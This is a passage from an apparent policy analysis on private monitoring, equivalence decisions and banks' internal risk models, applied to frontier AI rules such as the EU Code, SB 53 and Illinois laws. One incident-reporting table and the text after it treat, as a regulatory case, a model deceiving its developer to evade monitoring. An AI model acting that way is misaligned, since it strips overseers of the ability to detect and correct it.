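| Who approves it? | A national authority, after an EDPB opinion if the code crosses borders | The Commission, with advice from the AI Board |
| Who checks members? | A private monitor, with the authority behind it | The AI Office |
| Who pays for the checks? | Usually the members | The public |
| What does a company outside it owe? | Evidence that it complies with the law | An explanation of its alternative means |

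The Taskforce could, for example, help signatories agree on what counts as a "negligible" difference between two models' test scores. But it is no substitute for a monitor, because its members are competitors. They are poorly suited to investigating each other, and none would want to show the others its security arrangements.

Direct oversight by the AI Office avoids the problem of members paying their inspector. The Office also has powers that no private monitor has, including the power to fine companies and order changes to a model. But it still faces some pressure to be lenient, because officials who have spent years persuading companies to join the Code will not want to drive them out.

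The AI Code's main gap is the lack of routine inspections. A provider in the EU Cloud Code is assessed every year, even if nobody suspects it of wrongdoing. A signatory of the AI Code sends reports to the AI Office, which decides how closely to check them. If Norvale reported that two people approved every access to its weights, the Office could demand the logs, but the Code does not oblige it to check them every year. The public also has a smaller role under the AI Code. The GDPR requires a monitor to have a complaints procedure that anyone can find, whereas the Commission's complaints channel for the AI Act is for companies that build on a developer's model.

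Private monitoring is most useful when there are too many companies for a regulator to inspect. This is the case in data protection, but only a few frontier AI developers have models with systemic risk. Having few members also makes a monitor more dependent on each of them. If all members pay equal fees, a monitor with 30 members loses about 3% of its income when one leaves. A monitor with five loses 20%, and might have to dismiss the staff who found the problem at the departing member. A frontier AI monitor would also hold detailed knowledge of several developers' defences, which would make it a target for anyone who wanted to steal a model.

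There is still a case for private inspectors, because they can usually pay specialists more than a public office can, and the AI Office may struggle to recruit enough people who understand how to secure a large computing cluster. The EU could get much of this benefit without copying the GDPR's method of payment. The AI Office could collect a levy from developers, use it to hire private inspectors and assign one to each developer for a fixed term, so that no developer could choose its inspector or threaten to take its business elsewhere. Connecticut's pilot scheme, which has at most five approved verifiers, may show how much that safeguard matters, since verifiers competing for developers' business will have the same reason to be lenient as the monitors of the cloud codes.

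## Accepting compliance with another authority's rules

A regulator with too few inspectors can also rely on another regulator. Financial authorities in the EU and the United States let some foreign firms follow their home country's rules instead of local ones. The EU does this through equivalence decisions and American agencies through substituted compliance. Several American AI laws and bills now contain similar clauses. Experience in finance suggests that regulators can compare two sets of rules sensibly if they look at how each works in practice, but that they sometimes grant or withhold acceptance for reasons that have little to do with the rules.

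### How financial regulators compare rules

Suppose a German bank trades swaps, in which one side typically pays a fixed interest rate and the other a variable one, with American customers. The bank already follows European rules on capital, record-keeping and risk management. If it registers as a swap dealer in the United States, it must also meet American rules on the same subjects, and might have to keep two sets of records for one trade. Substituted compliance lets the bank keep only the European records.

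The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates most American swaps, made its first comparability determinations in December 2013. They covered Australia, Canada, the EU, Hong Kong, Japan and Switzerland. A foreign regulator, a dealer or a trade association can apply for a determination. The CFTC assesses each subject separately, asking what each American rule is for, whether the foreign rule achieves a comparable outcome, and how well the foreign authority supervises and enforces it. It can therefore accept part of a country's rules and refuse the rest. In 2013 it accepted most of the EU's rules on compliance officers but still required a certified annual compliance report in English.

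The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates swaps based on individual securities, issued its first order in 2020, for Germany. France, the UK, Spain and Switzerland followed in 2021. The SEC requires an agreement with the foreign authority on supervision and sharing information, and it never accepts a substitute for its rules against fraud. A bank that relies on the German order but breaks the German rule is no longer excused from the American one, so the SEC can charge it with breaking the American rule. The SEC can also change or withdraw an order after giving notice and inviting comments.

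In the EU, the European Commission first assesses the foreign country, which has no right to a favourable decision. For clearing houses, the Commission asks whether the country's binding rules are equivalent to the EU's, whether its authorities enforce them effectively, and whether it offers European clearing houses a similar route. The last condition concerns fair treatment of European firms, not the safety of the foreign clearing houses. Once the Commission has approved the country, each clearing house applies to the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) for recognition.

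Under a 2019 amendment, ESMA also directly supervises the foreign clearing houses that matter most to the EU's financial stability, two of which are in London. The EU thus relies less on foreign supervisors where a clearing house's failure would do it more damage. An AI regulator could similarly accept another authority's checks on less capable models and examine the most capable ones itself.

The European Commission can withdraw an equivalence decision at any time. In July 2019, it did so for the rules on credit rating agencies in Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Canada and Singapore, because the EU had tightened its own rules and those countries had not followed. The system is designed so that acceptance can end even if the foreign rules stay the same.

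### One day gross or two days net

The hardest comparison concerned clearing houses. A clearing house stands between the buyer and the seller of a financial contract and pays one if the other fails. To protect itself, it collects collateral, called margin, from its members, which are mostly large banks trading for themselves and for clients. If a member fails, the margin should cover any losses until the clearing house can close or transfer that member's positions.

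For exchange-traded contracts, American rules required enough margin to cover one day of price movements, and European rules required enough for two. But American clearing houses calculated client margin gross, counting every client's position in full. European ones could calculate it net, so that one client's bet on rising prices cancelled another's on falling prices. Each side could therefore describe its own rule as stricter.

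An example shows why both had reasonable arguments. Suppose one contract needs €100 of margin to cover one day. If price changes on different days are independent, the risk grows with the square root of time, so two days need €100 × √2, or about €141. Suppose also that a bank called Harrow clears trades for two clients and has its own account.

| Harrow's account | Positions | One day, gross | Two days, net |
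|---|---|---|---|
| Clients who agree | One holds 100 contracts, the other 50 | 150 × €100 = €15,000 | 150 × €141 ≈ €21,200 |
| Clients who disagree | One holds 100 contracts, the other has sold 80 | 180 × €100 = €18,000 | 20 × €141 ≈ €2,800 |
| Harrow's own trades | 100 bought and 80 sold | 20 × €100 = €2,000 | 20 × €141 ≈ €2,800 |

Neither rule is always stricter. When all the clients hold positions in the same direction, netting changes nothing and the European rule requires 41% more margin. The American rule requires more than six times as much when their positions largely offset each other, so a regulator that compared only the number of days would have got the second row badly wrong. The two rules require the same amount when the contracts sold come to about 17% of the contracts bought.

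The third row shows the real weakness in the American approach. Harrow is a single owner, so its purchases and sales cancel out under either rule. Gross calculation therefore adds nothing, and the American rule always yields about 29% less.

The European Commission and the CFTC announced a settlement in February 2016, after about three years of talks. American clearing houses that wanted recognition in the EU had to collect two days of margin on their members' own positions in exchange-traded contracts, but the EU accepted one day of gross margin for clients. The clearing houses also had to limit sudden increases in margin during a crisis and hold enough resources to survive the failure of their two largest members. American agricultural contracts traded and cleared in the United States were exempt from these conditions. In return, the CFTC accepted many of the EU's rules for European clearing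 houses.

These conditions addressed the specific gap and left most of the American system alone. The comparison also led the Commission to adopt an amendment to the EU's own rules in April 2016, letting European clearing houses use one day of gross margin for clients, subject to safeguards. This is one of the clearer cases of an alternative route spreading a method, although the EU also had a commercial motive, since its clearing houses had complained that American rivals could ask for less margin.

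Financial pressure, as well as technical argument, helped produce the deal. Without recognition, European banks would have needed much more capital for their business with American clearing houses, a change the EU had repeatedly postponed. Both sides wanted an agreement, so a careful comparison was worth the effort.

### When politics decides

Having equivalent rules may not be enough to keep an equivalence decision, as Switzerland's case shows. An EU law that took effect in January 2018 required investment firms to trade many shares only on EU exchanges or on foreign ones that the Commission considered equivalent. In December 2017, the Commission recognised American, Australian and Hong Kong exchanges as equivalent with no end date, but recognised Swiss exchanges for only one year. It linked any renewal to progress on a treaty covering Switzerland's wider relations with the EU. The treaty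 talks stalled, and after a six-month extension the decision lapsed on 30 June 2019, even though Swiss stock exchange rules had not become weaker.

Switzerland responded by banning EU exchanges from trading Swiss companies' shares. The EU rule covered only shares regularly traded in the EU, so the ban freed European investors to trade Swiss shares in Zurich. The exchange there lost little business and may have gained some.

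In the UK's case, political pressure both limited and prolonged the EU's recognition. When the UK left the single market at the end of 2020, its rules for clearing houses were almost identical to the EU's because it had copied the EU rules into its own law. The Commission still recognised them as equivalent only until June 2022, then extended the decision to June 2025 and later to June 2028. It set time limits because it wanted clearing to move from London to the EU. It kept extending them because European banks still depended on London, where most euro interest-rate swaps were cleared, and a sudden break could have endangered financial stability.

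An authority can therefore stop accepting another's rules while they are still sound, or keep accepting them after they have weakened because it has come to depend on the arrangement. The second danger may matter more for AI. If European companies and hospitals came to rely on a model overseen mainly by an American agency, the Commission would find it very hard to withdraw acceptance, even if evidence showed that the agency had stopped checking compliance.

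### The courts' test for personal data

Courts have been stricter about transfers of personal data. EU law allows such data to flow freely to a country that the Commission finds "adequate". In *Schrems I* (2015), the Court of Justice ruled that "adequate" means providing protection "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. The country may use different methods, but they must be effective in practice, and the Commission has little discretion in judging them.

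The case began when Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, complained about Facebook's transfers of data to the United States. A Commission decision of 2000, known as Safe Harbour, had accepted American companies that certified their own compliance with a set of privacy principles. The court struck down the decision because the principles did not bind American public authorities and Europeans had no effective legal remedy if intelligence agencies collected their data. More than 4,000 companies had been relying on Safe Harbour.

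The Commission replaced Safe Harbour in 2016 with the Privacy Shield, which added an ombudsperson to hear complaints about surveillance. The court struck down the Privacy Shield too in *Schrems II* (2020), finding that American surveillance programmes went beyond what was strictly necessary, and that the ombudsperson was not independent enough and could not bind the intelligence services.

The third arrangement, the Data Privacy Framework of 2023, has so far survived. Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul it, and the court dismissed his case in September 2025. It held that a new American review body for surveillance complaints was independent enough, and that checking bulk collection afterwards could be sufficient. But the court judged American law as it stood when the Commission adopted the decision in July 2023, so it did not consider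 changes made in Washington in 2025. Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice in October 2025.

Two features of data protection explain much of the difference from finance. It is a fundamental right under EU law, which limits how far the Commission can trade it for diplomatic or commercial gains, and anyone whose data crosses the Atlantic can complain, as Schrems did, and may bring the question to court. Hardly anyone outside the financial industry has both a reason and the legal standing to challenge a decision about clearing-house margin. Most people who might be harmed by an unsafe AI model would probably find it equally hard to challenge a regulator's acceptance of foreign safety rules.

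A strict court also makes a mistaken acceptance expensive for the companies that relied on it. The two *Schrems* rulings took effect with no transition period. Meta, Facebook's parent company, continued its transfers after 2020 under standard contracts, another legal route that the court had left open in principle. In 2023, the Irish data protection authority fined it €1.2 billion because the contracts didn't solve the surveillance problem. A developer that builds its compliance around another authority's rules takes a similar risk, unless the law protects those who relied on the acceptance in good faith.

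### California's clause on incident reports

SB 53's recognition clause covers only incident reporting, so no federal rule can replace the duty to publish a safety framework. Under the statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) may, but need not, designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document for this purpose. The federal text must have "substantially equivalent" or stricter reporting standards and be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. Cal OES must revoke the designation if the text no longer meets these conditions.

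The federal standard need not be binding, because a guidance document is enough. Suppose a federal agency publishes voluntary advice to report incidents within 72 hours, and Cal OES designates it. Once Norvale declares that it will follow the advice, missing the deadline violates California law. California can thus enforce federal advice against any developer that opts into it, even if the federal agency never would.

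The test is weaker than the financial ones in two respects. It covers the federal text and its purpose, but not whether a federal agency supervises the developers. It also does not require the federal rule to provide for reports to California. If Norvale reported a serious incident only to a federal agency that took no action, California could punish a late report but might not know the incident had happened. The annual summary of incidents that Cal OES must produce from January 2027 would also become less complete as more developers chose the federal route.

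Cal OES does not appear to have designated a federal alternative. The office's page for developers, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, directs them to the state's own portal and mentions no federal option. There may be nothing suitable to designate because, as CSIS explains, the June 2026 executive order on frontier models created only a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access to models.

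The EU Code is not eligible because the clause covers only federal texts. Comparing it with SB 53 is still useful, since the two differ in much the same way as the margin rules did. Kodama and Chen list the deadlines under both, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for legislators, *SB 53* (2025), sets out which events count in California.

| Event | SB 53 | The Code |
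|---|---|---|
| Thieves copy the weights and nobody is hurt | No report | 5 days |
| A death results from the theft | 15 days | 5 days for the theft, 10 for the death |
| Outside a test, a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring, which materially increases catastrophic risk, but no harm has followed | 15 days | None of the listed deadlines applies |
| An incident creates an imminent risk of death | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

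If Norvale's weights were stolen, it would report the theft to the AI Office within five days but might report nothing to California until somebody was injured. California would probably be told first if Norvale's model started deceiving its own monitors, so calling either regime stricter overall would be misleading. A sensible recognition clause would accept the Code's deadlines for theft and keep California's for deceptive models and imminent danger, much as the EU kept its two-day rule only for members' own accounts.

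### OpenAI's proposal

In August 2025, while California was still debating SB 53, OpenAI proposed a much broader form of recognition. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, a letter to Governor Newsom, the company's chief global affairs officer asked the state to treat developers as compliant with its requirements if they "sign onto a parallel regulatory framework" such as the EU Code, or if they make a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency (Lehane, 2025). OpenAI had by then announced that it would sign the Code and had committed to working with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests frontier models for capabilities relevant to national security.

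The letter argues that California would otherwise duplicate requirements that developers already meet elsewhere. This is partly true, since CSIS compared nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks and found the same four core measures in all of them: a safety framework, its publication, risk assessment and risk mitigation. Lehane also argues that federal agencies can run tests that a state cannot, because some tests need sensitive information and national security expertise. A state office would indeed struggle to judge whether a model gives dangerous help with a classified weapons problem. Rewarding developers that submit to federal tests would encourage more of them to do so.

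Critics objected mainly to how much California would have given up. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a small non-profit that sponsored SB 53, argued that the proposal could have exempted OpenAI and other major developers from key requirements (Goldman, 2025, *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*). Later events support his argument. By mid-2026, according to CSIS, CAISI had agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI to evaluate their models before release, so all five would probably have qualified for an exemption without changing anything they did.

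In *The Safe Harbor Trap*, the blogger nomadsvagabonds distinguishes harmonisation, which aligns definitions and cuts duplicate paperwork, from substitution, which lets one regime replace another. The blogger argues that OpenAI described harmonisation but asked for substitution. The post also points out that the Code is voluntary and, unlike SB 53, largely leaves publication optional. CAISI's agreements are narrower still, because they cover testing but not the public documents or whistleblower protections that SB 53 requires.

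The proposal's most serious flaw is that it would have accepted a signature as compliance. A German bank must follow the German rules to get substituted compliance, and the SEC can charge it if it doesn't. Under OpenAI's wording, a developer that signed the Code and then neglected it would still have counted as compliant in California. The European Commission doesn't treat a signature as proof of compliance, so California would have given the Code more legal effect than the EU does. Because the Code applies to models on the EU market, a developer could also have kept a risky model out of Europe, sold it in California and relied on its signature for compliance there.

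OpenAI could have met most of these objections by asking California to accept only a developer's risk assessment under the Code, and only for models that the assessment actually covered. California would have kept its own rules on publication and whistleblowers, and would have treated a breach of the Code as a breach of state law. Norvale would then write one risk assessment instead of two, and the public would lose little.

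SB 53, which Newsom signed at the end of September 2025, contains only the narrow clause on incident reports. OpenAI has since changed its approach. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) praises the laws of California, New York and Illinois and urges other states to pass matching ones until Congress sets a national standard. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company made this request in August 2026. Identical state laws would leave developers with little need for recognition between states, but the three laws that Lehane praises differ, and each legislature can amend its own.

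### Illinois and the federal bills

Illinois enacted the broadest recognition clause so far in SB 315, now the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538*. The state agency that administers it must designate federal texts that meet more conditions than California requires. A federal text must have equivalent or stricter incident reporting, aim to address catastrophic risk in ways "substantially equivalent to this Act", and require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois. No federal law appears to require such audits yet, so the agency may have nothing to designate for some time.

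A federal rule could meet one state's test but not the other's. SB 53 normally allows 15 days for reporting an incident, while Illinois allows 72 hours. (CSIS's comparison gives 15 days for Illinois, but the Act as passed sets 72 hours.) A federal deadline of seven days would be stricter than California's and much looser than Illinois's. Norvale could rely on it in California but would probably still have to file separately in Illinois, unless Illinois read "substantially" very loosely.

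Illinois also offers a larger benefit. A developer that follows the designated federal text counts as complying with the whole Act, "to the extent that" it meets the federal standards. This wording can be read in two ways. Suppose Congress required audits and 72-hour reports but no internal channel for anonymous complaints. On a narrow reading, Norvale would still have to provide the channel, because no federal standard replaces that duty. On a broad reading, it would not, because meeting every federal standard would satisfy the entire Act. The narrow reading fits the purpose of the clause better, but the text doesn't settle the question. The CFTC avoids the problem by naming the subjects on which it accepts foreign rules.

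A separate Illinois bill, SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, applied the idea to lawsuits. It would protect a developer from liability for "critical harms", such as the death or serious injury of 100 people through certain weapons or crimes, unless the developer caused them intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, the developer would have to publish and follow a safety protocol and publish a report on the model. A developer with a "substantially similar" protocol could instead agree to be bound by the EU's code requirements or make a testing agreement with a federal agency. Complying with another state's similar framework would also be enough.

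| | SB 53 | Illinois SB 315 | Illinois SB 3444 | OpenAI's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What could stand in | Designated federal rules or guidance | Designated federal rules or guidance that also require audits | EU code requirements, a federal testing agreement or another state's framework | The EU Code or a federal safety agreement |
| Who decides in advance | Cal OES | The state agency, after consulting the attorney general | Nobody | Nobody |
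| What the developer gains | Compliance on incident reporting | Compliance with the Act, to a disputed extent | Protection from lawsuits | Compliance with the state's requirements |
| If it breaks the substitute | State violation | State violation | Not stated for the EU or federal route | Not stated |

SB 3444 is closer to OpenAI's proposal than to the law Illinois enacted. No official would decide in advance what counts as "substantially similar", so a court would first consider the question only after a disaster, when victims sued. If the court read the phrase broadly, the victims would lose their claims because of a promise the developer had made to a different government.

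Congress may make all of these clauses irrelevant. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a bipartisan draft published in June 2026, would suspend state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In their place, it would introduce federal rules on transparency, incident reporting, whistleblowers and independent verification (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). Senators have been negotiating another draft that would also override state laws, but would impose a duty of care on developers and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Neither proposal appears to have become law.

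Overriding state law in this way, known as preemption, saves developers even more duplication than recognition does, but it lets Congress, rather than the states, judge whether the federal rules are good enough. Recognition allows California to return to its own rule if the federal one weakens, which it could not do while preemption lasts. Giving up that option would be worthwhile if the federal law were stronger, and the power to block a model goes well beyond anything in SB 53. But states would be worse off if Congress passed demanding rules and then gave the agency too little money to enforce them. Congress could reduce that risk by letting state rules apply again if the agency failed to carry out its duties.

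### Sharing test results without accepting the verdict

A regulator can also use another authority's evidence without accepting its rules. Christoph (2026) proposes in *The EU's Real AI Leverage* that regulators agree on the minimum contents of a report on a model's safety tests. The report would identify the version tested, how much access the testers had, how they tried to draw out dangerous abilities, which statistical methods they used and which hazards they covered. Japanese or Australian regulators could then read a report written for the EU AI Office and decide whether the tests met their own requirements.

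Suppose Norvale spends four weeks testing a model's ability to help with cyberattacks and reports that the model solved 12 of 200 difficult tasks. One regulator may accept that result, and another may want further tests. Neither regulator has to trust the other's judgement, and Norvale pays for the original tests only once. The regulators would have to agree on what a report must contain, which is much easier than agreeing on how safe a model must be.

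This would save developers less than full recognition, because each authority would still reach its own decision. But a second regulator reading the same evidence might notice a flaw the first had missed. A diplomatic quarrel would also be less disruptive, since there would be no equivalence decision to withdraw. The method depends on honest and detailed reports. If Norvale's testers had seen only a version of the model that refused dangerous requests, every regulator that reused their report would underestimate the same risk, unless the testers had stated in it how much access they were given.

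## Banks' own risk models in place of the regulator's formula

Regulators have most reason to doubt a firm's figures when those figures determine how much the rules will cost the firm. Large banks have been in this position since 2007, when the international Basel II agreement began letting them use their own estimates of loan risk instead of weights fixed by regulators. This is the best-documented case of firms substituting their own method for the regulator's, because supervisors can later check which borrowers defaulted. The banks' models ranked borrowers fairly well, but many estimates were too low, especially at banks short of capital.

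### From a default estimate to a capital requirement

A bank's capital is the money its shareholders have put in or left in the business, and it absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. Banks usually prefer to hold less of it, so regulators set a minimum. The 1988 Basel I agreement set this at 8% of risk-weighted assets, the sum of a bank's loans after each is multiplied by a risk weight. Ordinary company loans all had a weight of 100%, so a €100 million loan needed €8 million of capital whichever company borrowed it. This encouraged banks to lend to riskier companies, which paid more interest but required no more capital.

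Basel II kept fixed weights as its standard method but added an alternative. An approved bank could estimate the probability that a borrower would default within a year and enter it in a formula that produced the capital requirement. Under the more advanced version, the bank also estimated how much it would lose after a default. The Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) explains the formula, which for a company loan is:

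K = [LGD × N((G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R)) − PD × LGD] × (1 + (M − 2.5) × b) / (1 − 1.5 × b)

K is the capital needed per euro lent, PD is the probability of default, LGD is the share of the loan lost after a default, and M is the loan's maturity in years. R measures how closely borrowers' fortunes move together, and b adjusts for the extra risk of longer loans. Regulators set both R and b as functions of PD. N is the cumulative normal distribution, and G is its inverse.

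In words, the formula turns the default rate of an average year into the rate for a year so bad that only one in a thousand should be worse. It then works out the loss, subtracts the average loss (which the bank should cover from its income and provisions) and adjusts for maturity. Here it is for a €100 million loan with a 45% loss after default and a maturity of 2.5 years:

| Step | Bank estimates 1% | Bank estimates 0.5% |
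|---|---|---|
| Default rate in a very bad year | 14.0% | 9.8% |
| Loss in that year, as a share of lending | 6.31% | 4.40% |
| After subtracting the average loss | 5.86% | 4.17% |
| After the maturity adjustment | 7.39% | 5.57% |
| Risk weight (the previous line divided by 8%) | 92.3% | 69.6% |
| Capital needed | €7.39 million | €5.57 million |

*Illustrative IRB Risk Weights* (2019), a copy of an annex to Basel II, gives the same weights. Halving the estimate therefore saves the bank €1.82 million of capital, about a quarter of the total. A cut of a given size saves the most capital for borrowers that already look safe. Lowering an estimate from 0.10% to 0.05% reduces the weight by ten percentage points, while lowering one from 1% to 0.95% reduces it by only about two.

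### What supervisors checked first

A bank needed supervisors' approval before it could use its own risk models. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) describes the process in Germany. A bank first gave supervisors a plan for moving its loans to the new method, one portfolio at a time, within five years. For each portfolio, it had to show that it had already used the model in its own business for at least three years. Supervisors then examined the model and withheld approval until they were satisfied.

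After approval, the bank could not move individual loans in or out of the portfolio. Every year it had to compare the model's estimates with actual defaults and correct the model if the two differed. BIS's *Basel Framework* also lists governance and disclosure requirements among the conditions for entering the scheme and staying in it. A frontier developer outside the EU's Code faces no comparable requirements before it releases a model.

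### Different estimates for the same borrower

A bank may report a low risk estimate without cheating, either because it knows its borrower unusually well or because its model is poor. Basel II also deliberately set slightly lower capital requirements under the new method, to compensate banks for the cost of adopting it. Researchers therefore looked for cases in which the risk was the same but banks had more to gain from understating it in some than in others.

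Germany moved to internal models gradually, and banks reported default estimates even for portfolios awaiting approval, though those estimates did not yet affect their capital requirements. Two banks could therefore assess the same company in the same year, with only one bank's estimate affecting its capital requirement. Behn and colleagues compared these assessments using the German central bank's register of large loans from 2008 to 2012. Of the 1,603 banks in their data, 45 had adopted internal models. Estimates that counted towards capital were 22% to 29% lower than those that did not. For a typical borrower, correcting an error of that size would raise the capital requirement by 12.5% to 17.5%.

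The estimates used to set capital requirements were also lower than actual default rates in every year of the study, including the recovery after the 2009 recession. Estimates not used for this purpose were about right in the first year and slightly too high afterwards. Among the quarter of loans that banks rated safest, the average estimated default rate was 0.06%, but 0.53% of borrowers defaulted. If banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for the unsecured part of the loans, an increase of 76%. The quarter rated safest accounted for €24.4 billion of that.

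Some of this may have a fairly innocent explanation. If the bank most optimistic about a company offers the best terms and wins the loan, risk estimates for new loans will be too low even if every bank is honest. This fits the findings that banks did not lower their estimates for existing loans when a portfolio moved to their own models, and that the problem was worse in new loans. But an optimistic bank should also charge less interest. In the smaller sample for which Behn and colleagues could work out interest rates, banks charged more on the loans whose estimates counted towards capital requirements, which suggests that they knew about the risk. The researchers do not allege fraud, but think that banks used the discretion the rules gave them, perhaps by leaving out unfavourable information that was hard to verify.

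Several banks share each American syndicated loan, so their risk estimates can be compared even more directly. In *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, Plosser and Santos (2014) compared 15 banks' estimates from 2010 to 2013 with the median for the same loan. Banks with less capital reported lower risk, and the gap between them and high-capital banks reached one percentage point, enough to change the risk-weighted value of a typical loan by a third.

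Some banks may be more optimistic than others, so Plosser and Santos also compared each bank with itself over time. A bank's risk estimates still tended to be lower, relative to the other banks', when it had less capital. They then checked whether the estimates helped explain the interest rates that banks charged. A sincerely optimistic bank should charge rates that match its estimates, but low-capital banks' estimates explained their rates less well. A weakness of the study is that some of the 15 banks were still in a trial period, when their estimates did not yet determine how much capital they needed.

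Many differences between banks' risk estimates are not attempts to lower capital requirements. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, found that nine large American banks often disagreed about the risk of loans they shared, but that only a few were consistently high or low. *Banking on Disagreement*, by Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, attributes such disagreements partly to differences between credit models, and also to incentives and private information. A single low estimate is therefore weak evidence of manipulation, but a bank warrants investigation if its estimates are low on hundreds of loans and fall further when it is short of capital.

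### What happened after approval

*The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights* (Mariathasan and Merrouche, 2013) studied 115 banks in 21 countries before and after supervisors approved their models. Approval lowered risk-weighted assets by 2.9% of total assets. This raised the average bank's reported capital ratio from 10.57% to 11.21% without any new capital.

Researchers considered four reasons why reported risk fell when banks used their own models: the banks had moved into safer loans, measured risk more accurately, used faulty models or manipulated the results. The fall was larger at weakly capitalised banks and in countries where supervisors had many such models to oversee, and smaller where external audits were stricter. This suggests manipulation rather than honest mistakes, which should not depend on how strict the auditors are. Banks that later collapsed or needed rescuing provide further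 evidence. Their reported risk generally rose beforehand if they used fixed weights, but fell at weakly capitalised banks that used their own models.

The test of whether banks moved into safer loans is less convincing. It had only 148 observations because few banks published a detailed breakdown of their lending. In one version of the analysis, the effect of approval disappeared overall but remained for weakly capitalised banks. Mariathasan and Merrouche conclude that manipulation explains part of the fall, which seems about as much as their data can support.

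Predictions of trading losses are quicker to check, because a bank learns each day whether it has lost more than it predicted. Banks report a "value at risk", the loss they expect to exceed on only one trading day in 100, and regulators base a capital requirement on it. A bank that takes bigger risks should report a bigger figure, but its losses should still exceed that figure only one day in 100.

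Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, counted these breaches at 16 large banks from 2002 to 2013. The banks averaged 0.54 breaches a quarter, close to the 0.63 that accurate models would produce. But after a bank's capital fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more breaches in the next quarter. This estimate controls for lasting differences between banks and for shocks that hit them all at once.

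A crisis might still have both destroyed a particular bank's capital and made its model unreliable. Begley and colleagues used the penalty rules to test this. A bank with up to four breaches in a year faces no penalty, while a fifth brings closer scrutiny and a higher capital requirement. A bank just below the limit therefore has a stronger reason to avoid another breach than a bank just above it, which has already incurred much of the penalty. Their models should be similar in quality, yet banks just above the limit had almost five times as many breaches in the following quarter. This is good but not conclusive evidence of a motive, since a bank that has just had its fifth breach may also have the worse model.

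### In defence of the models

Unlike fixed weights, internal models distinguish between a profitable supermarket chain and a company close to bankruptcy. Behn and colleagues found that models already approved for setting capital were slightly better than those awaiting approval at separating companies that later defaulted from those that did not. A model can rank borrowers correctly by risk and still underestimate the risk of every one. Capital requirements based on those estimates would be too low, but a loan officer could still use the ranking to choose between applicants.

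Banks with approved models also increased lending most to companies they considered safe, as regulators had hoped, but these were the loans whose risk they understated most. The rule requiring three years of prior use made banks collect data on defaults and use the models in their own decisions, instead of producing them only for the supervisor.

Mariathasan and Merrouche's earlier working paper, also called *The manipulation of Basel risk-weights*, offers some support for risk weights. For banks under Basel II, the ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets predicted failure better than the ratio of capital to total assets when the risk of a crisis was low. When that risk was high, and regulators most needed a good predictor, the ratio to total assets did better.

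### Inspections, input limits and the output floor

Regulators have kept internal models but reduced what a bank can gain from them. The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, began a targeted review of models in 2016. According to an ECB newsletter (2021), its staff carried out 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks and made more than 5,000 findings, about a third of which they expected to have a material effect. Banks could continue using their models, sometimes with conditions.

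The ECB (2021) reported that the corrections raised risk-weighted assets by about €275 billion, or 12% for the models investigated. At a capital requirement of 8%, that means €22 billion more capital. GlobalCapital's *ECB* (2021) puts the effect on banks' main capital ratio at 0.71 percentage points. Some banks had underestimated their losses after a default, according to Reuters' *ECB finds top euro zone banks underreport risk* (2021). The review did not establish how many of the errors were deliberate, but it shows how much a supervisor can find by re-examining models already in use.

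Another fix limits the estimates that banks may enter in the formula. The Basel Committee's 2017 reforms raise the lowest probability of default that a bank may assume for a company from 0.03% to 0.05%. In the Basel II formula, that would raise the minimum capital for the €100 million loan from €1.16 million to €1.57 million. The reforms also stop banks from using their own estimates of losses after default for loans to companies with annual revenue above €500 million.

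The same reforms introduced an output floor, which prevents a bank's total risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5% of what the standard method would give. For a bank whose entire business consists of loans like the one in the example, with a standard weight of 100%, reporting a default probability of 0.5% would give a weight of 69.6%. The floor raises this to 72.5%, and the bank's capital from €5.57 million to €5.80 million per loan. If the true probability is 1%, the bank should have had €7.39 million, so the floor recovers only about an eighth of the shortfall. The floor also penalises honest banks with very safe loans, because it applies whether or not a bank's estimates are accurate. If a bank's borrowers really have a 0.25% chance of default, the formula gives a weight of 49.5%, and the floor raises that to 72.5% as well.

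The EU has applied a floor since January 2025. The floor is 55% in 2026 and should reach 72.5% in 2030, with easier treatment for some loans until the end of 2032. The UK's floor starts at 60% in January 2027 and should also reach 72.5% in 2030.

In the United States, a 2010 law already stops large banks from using their own models to go below the standard minimum requirement. In 2023, regulators proposed adding the 72.5% floor and largely ending the use of internal models for credit risk. They issued a new package on 19 March 2026, according to a Columbia Law School blog. This package rescinded the 2023 plan (R Street Institute, *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update*, 2026). In May, Bautzer and Wilkes reported in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* (2026) that the new proposal had no implementation deadline. The 72.5% floor does not appear to have taken effect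 in the United States.

### Developers that set their own risk thresholds

Frontier developers have more freedom than these banks had. A bank supplied one or more inputs to a formula that regulators wrote. Under the EU's Code, a signatory chooses many of its own tests and defines the criteria for acceptable results. Meta, which has not signed the Code, also sets its own risk levels.

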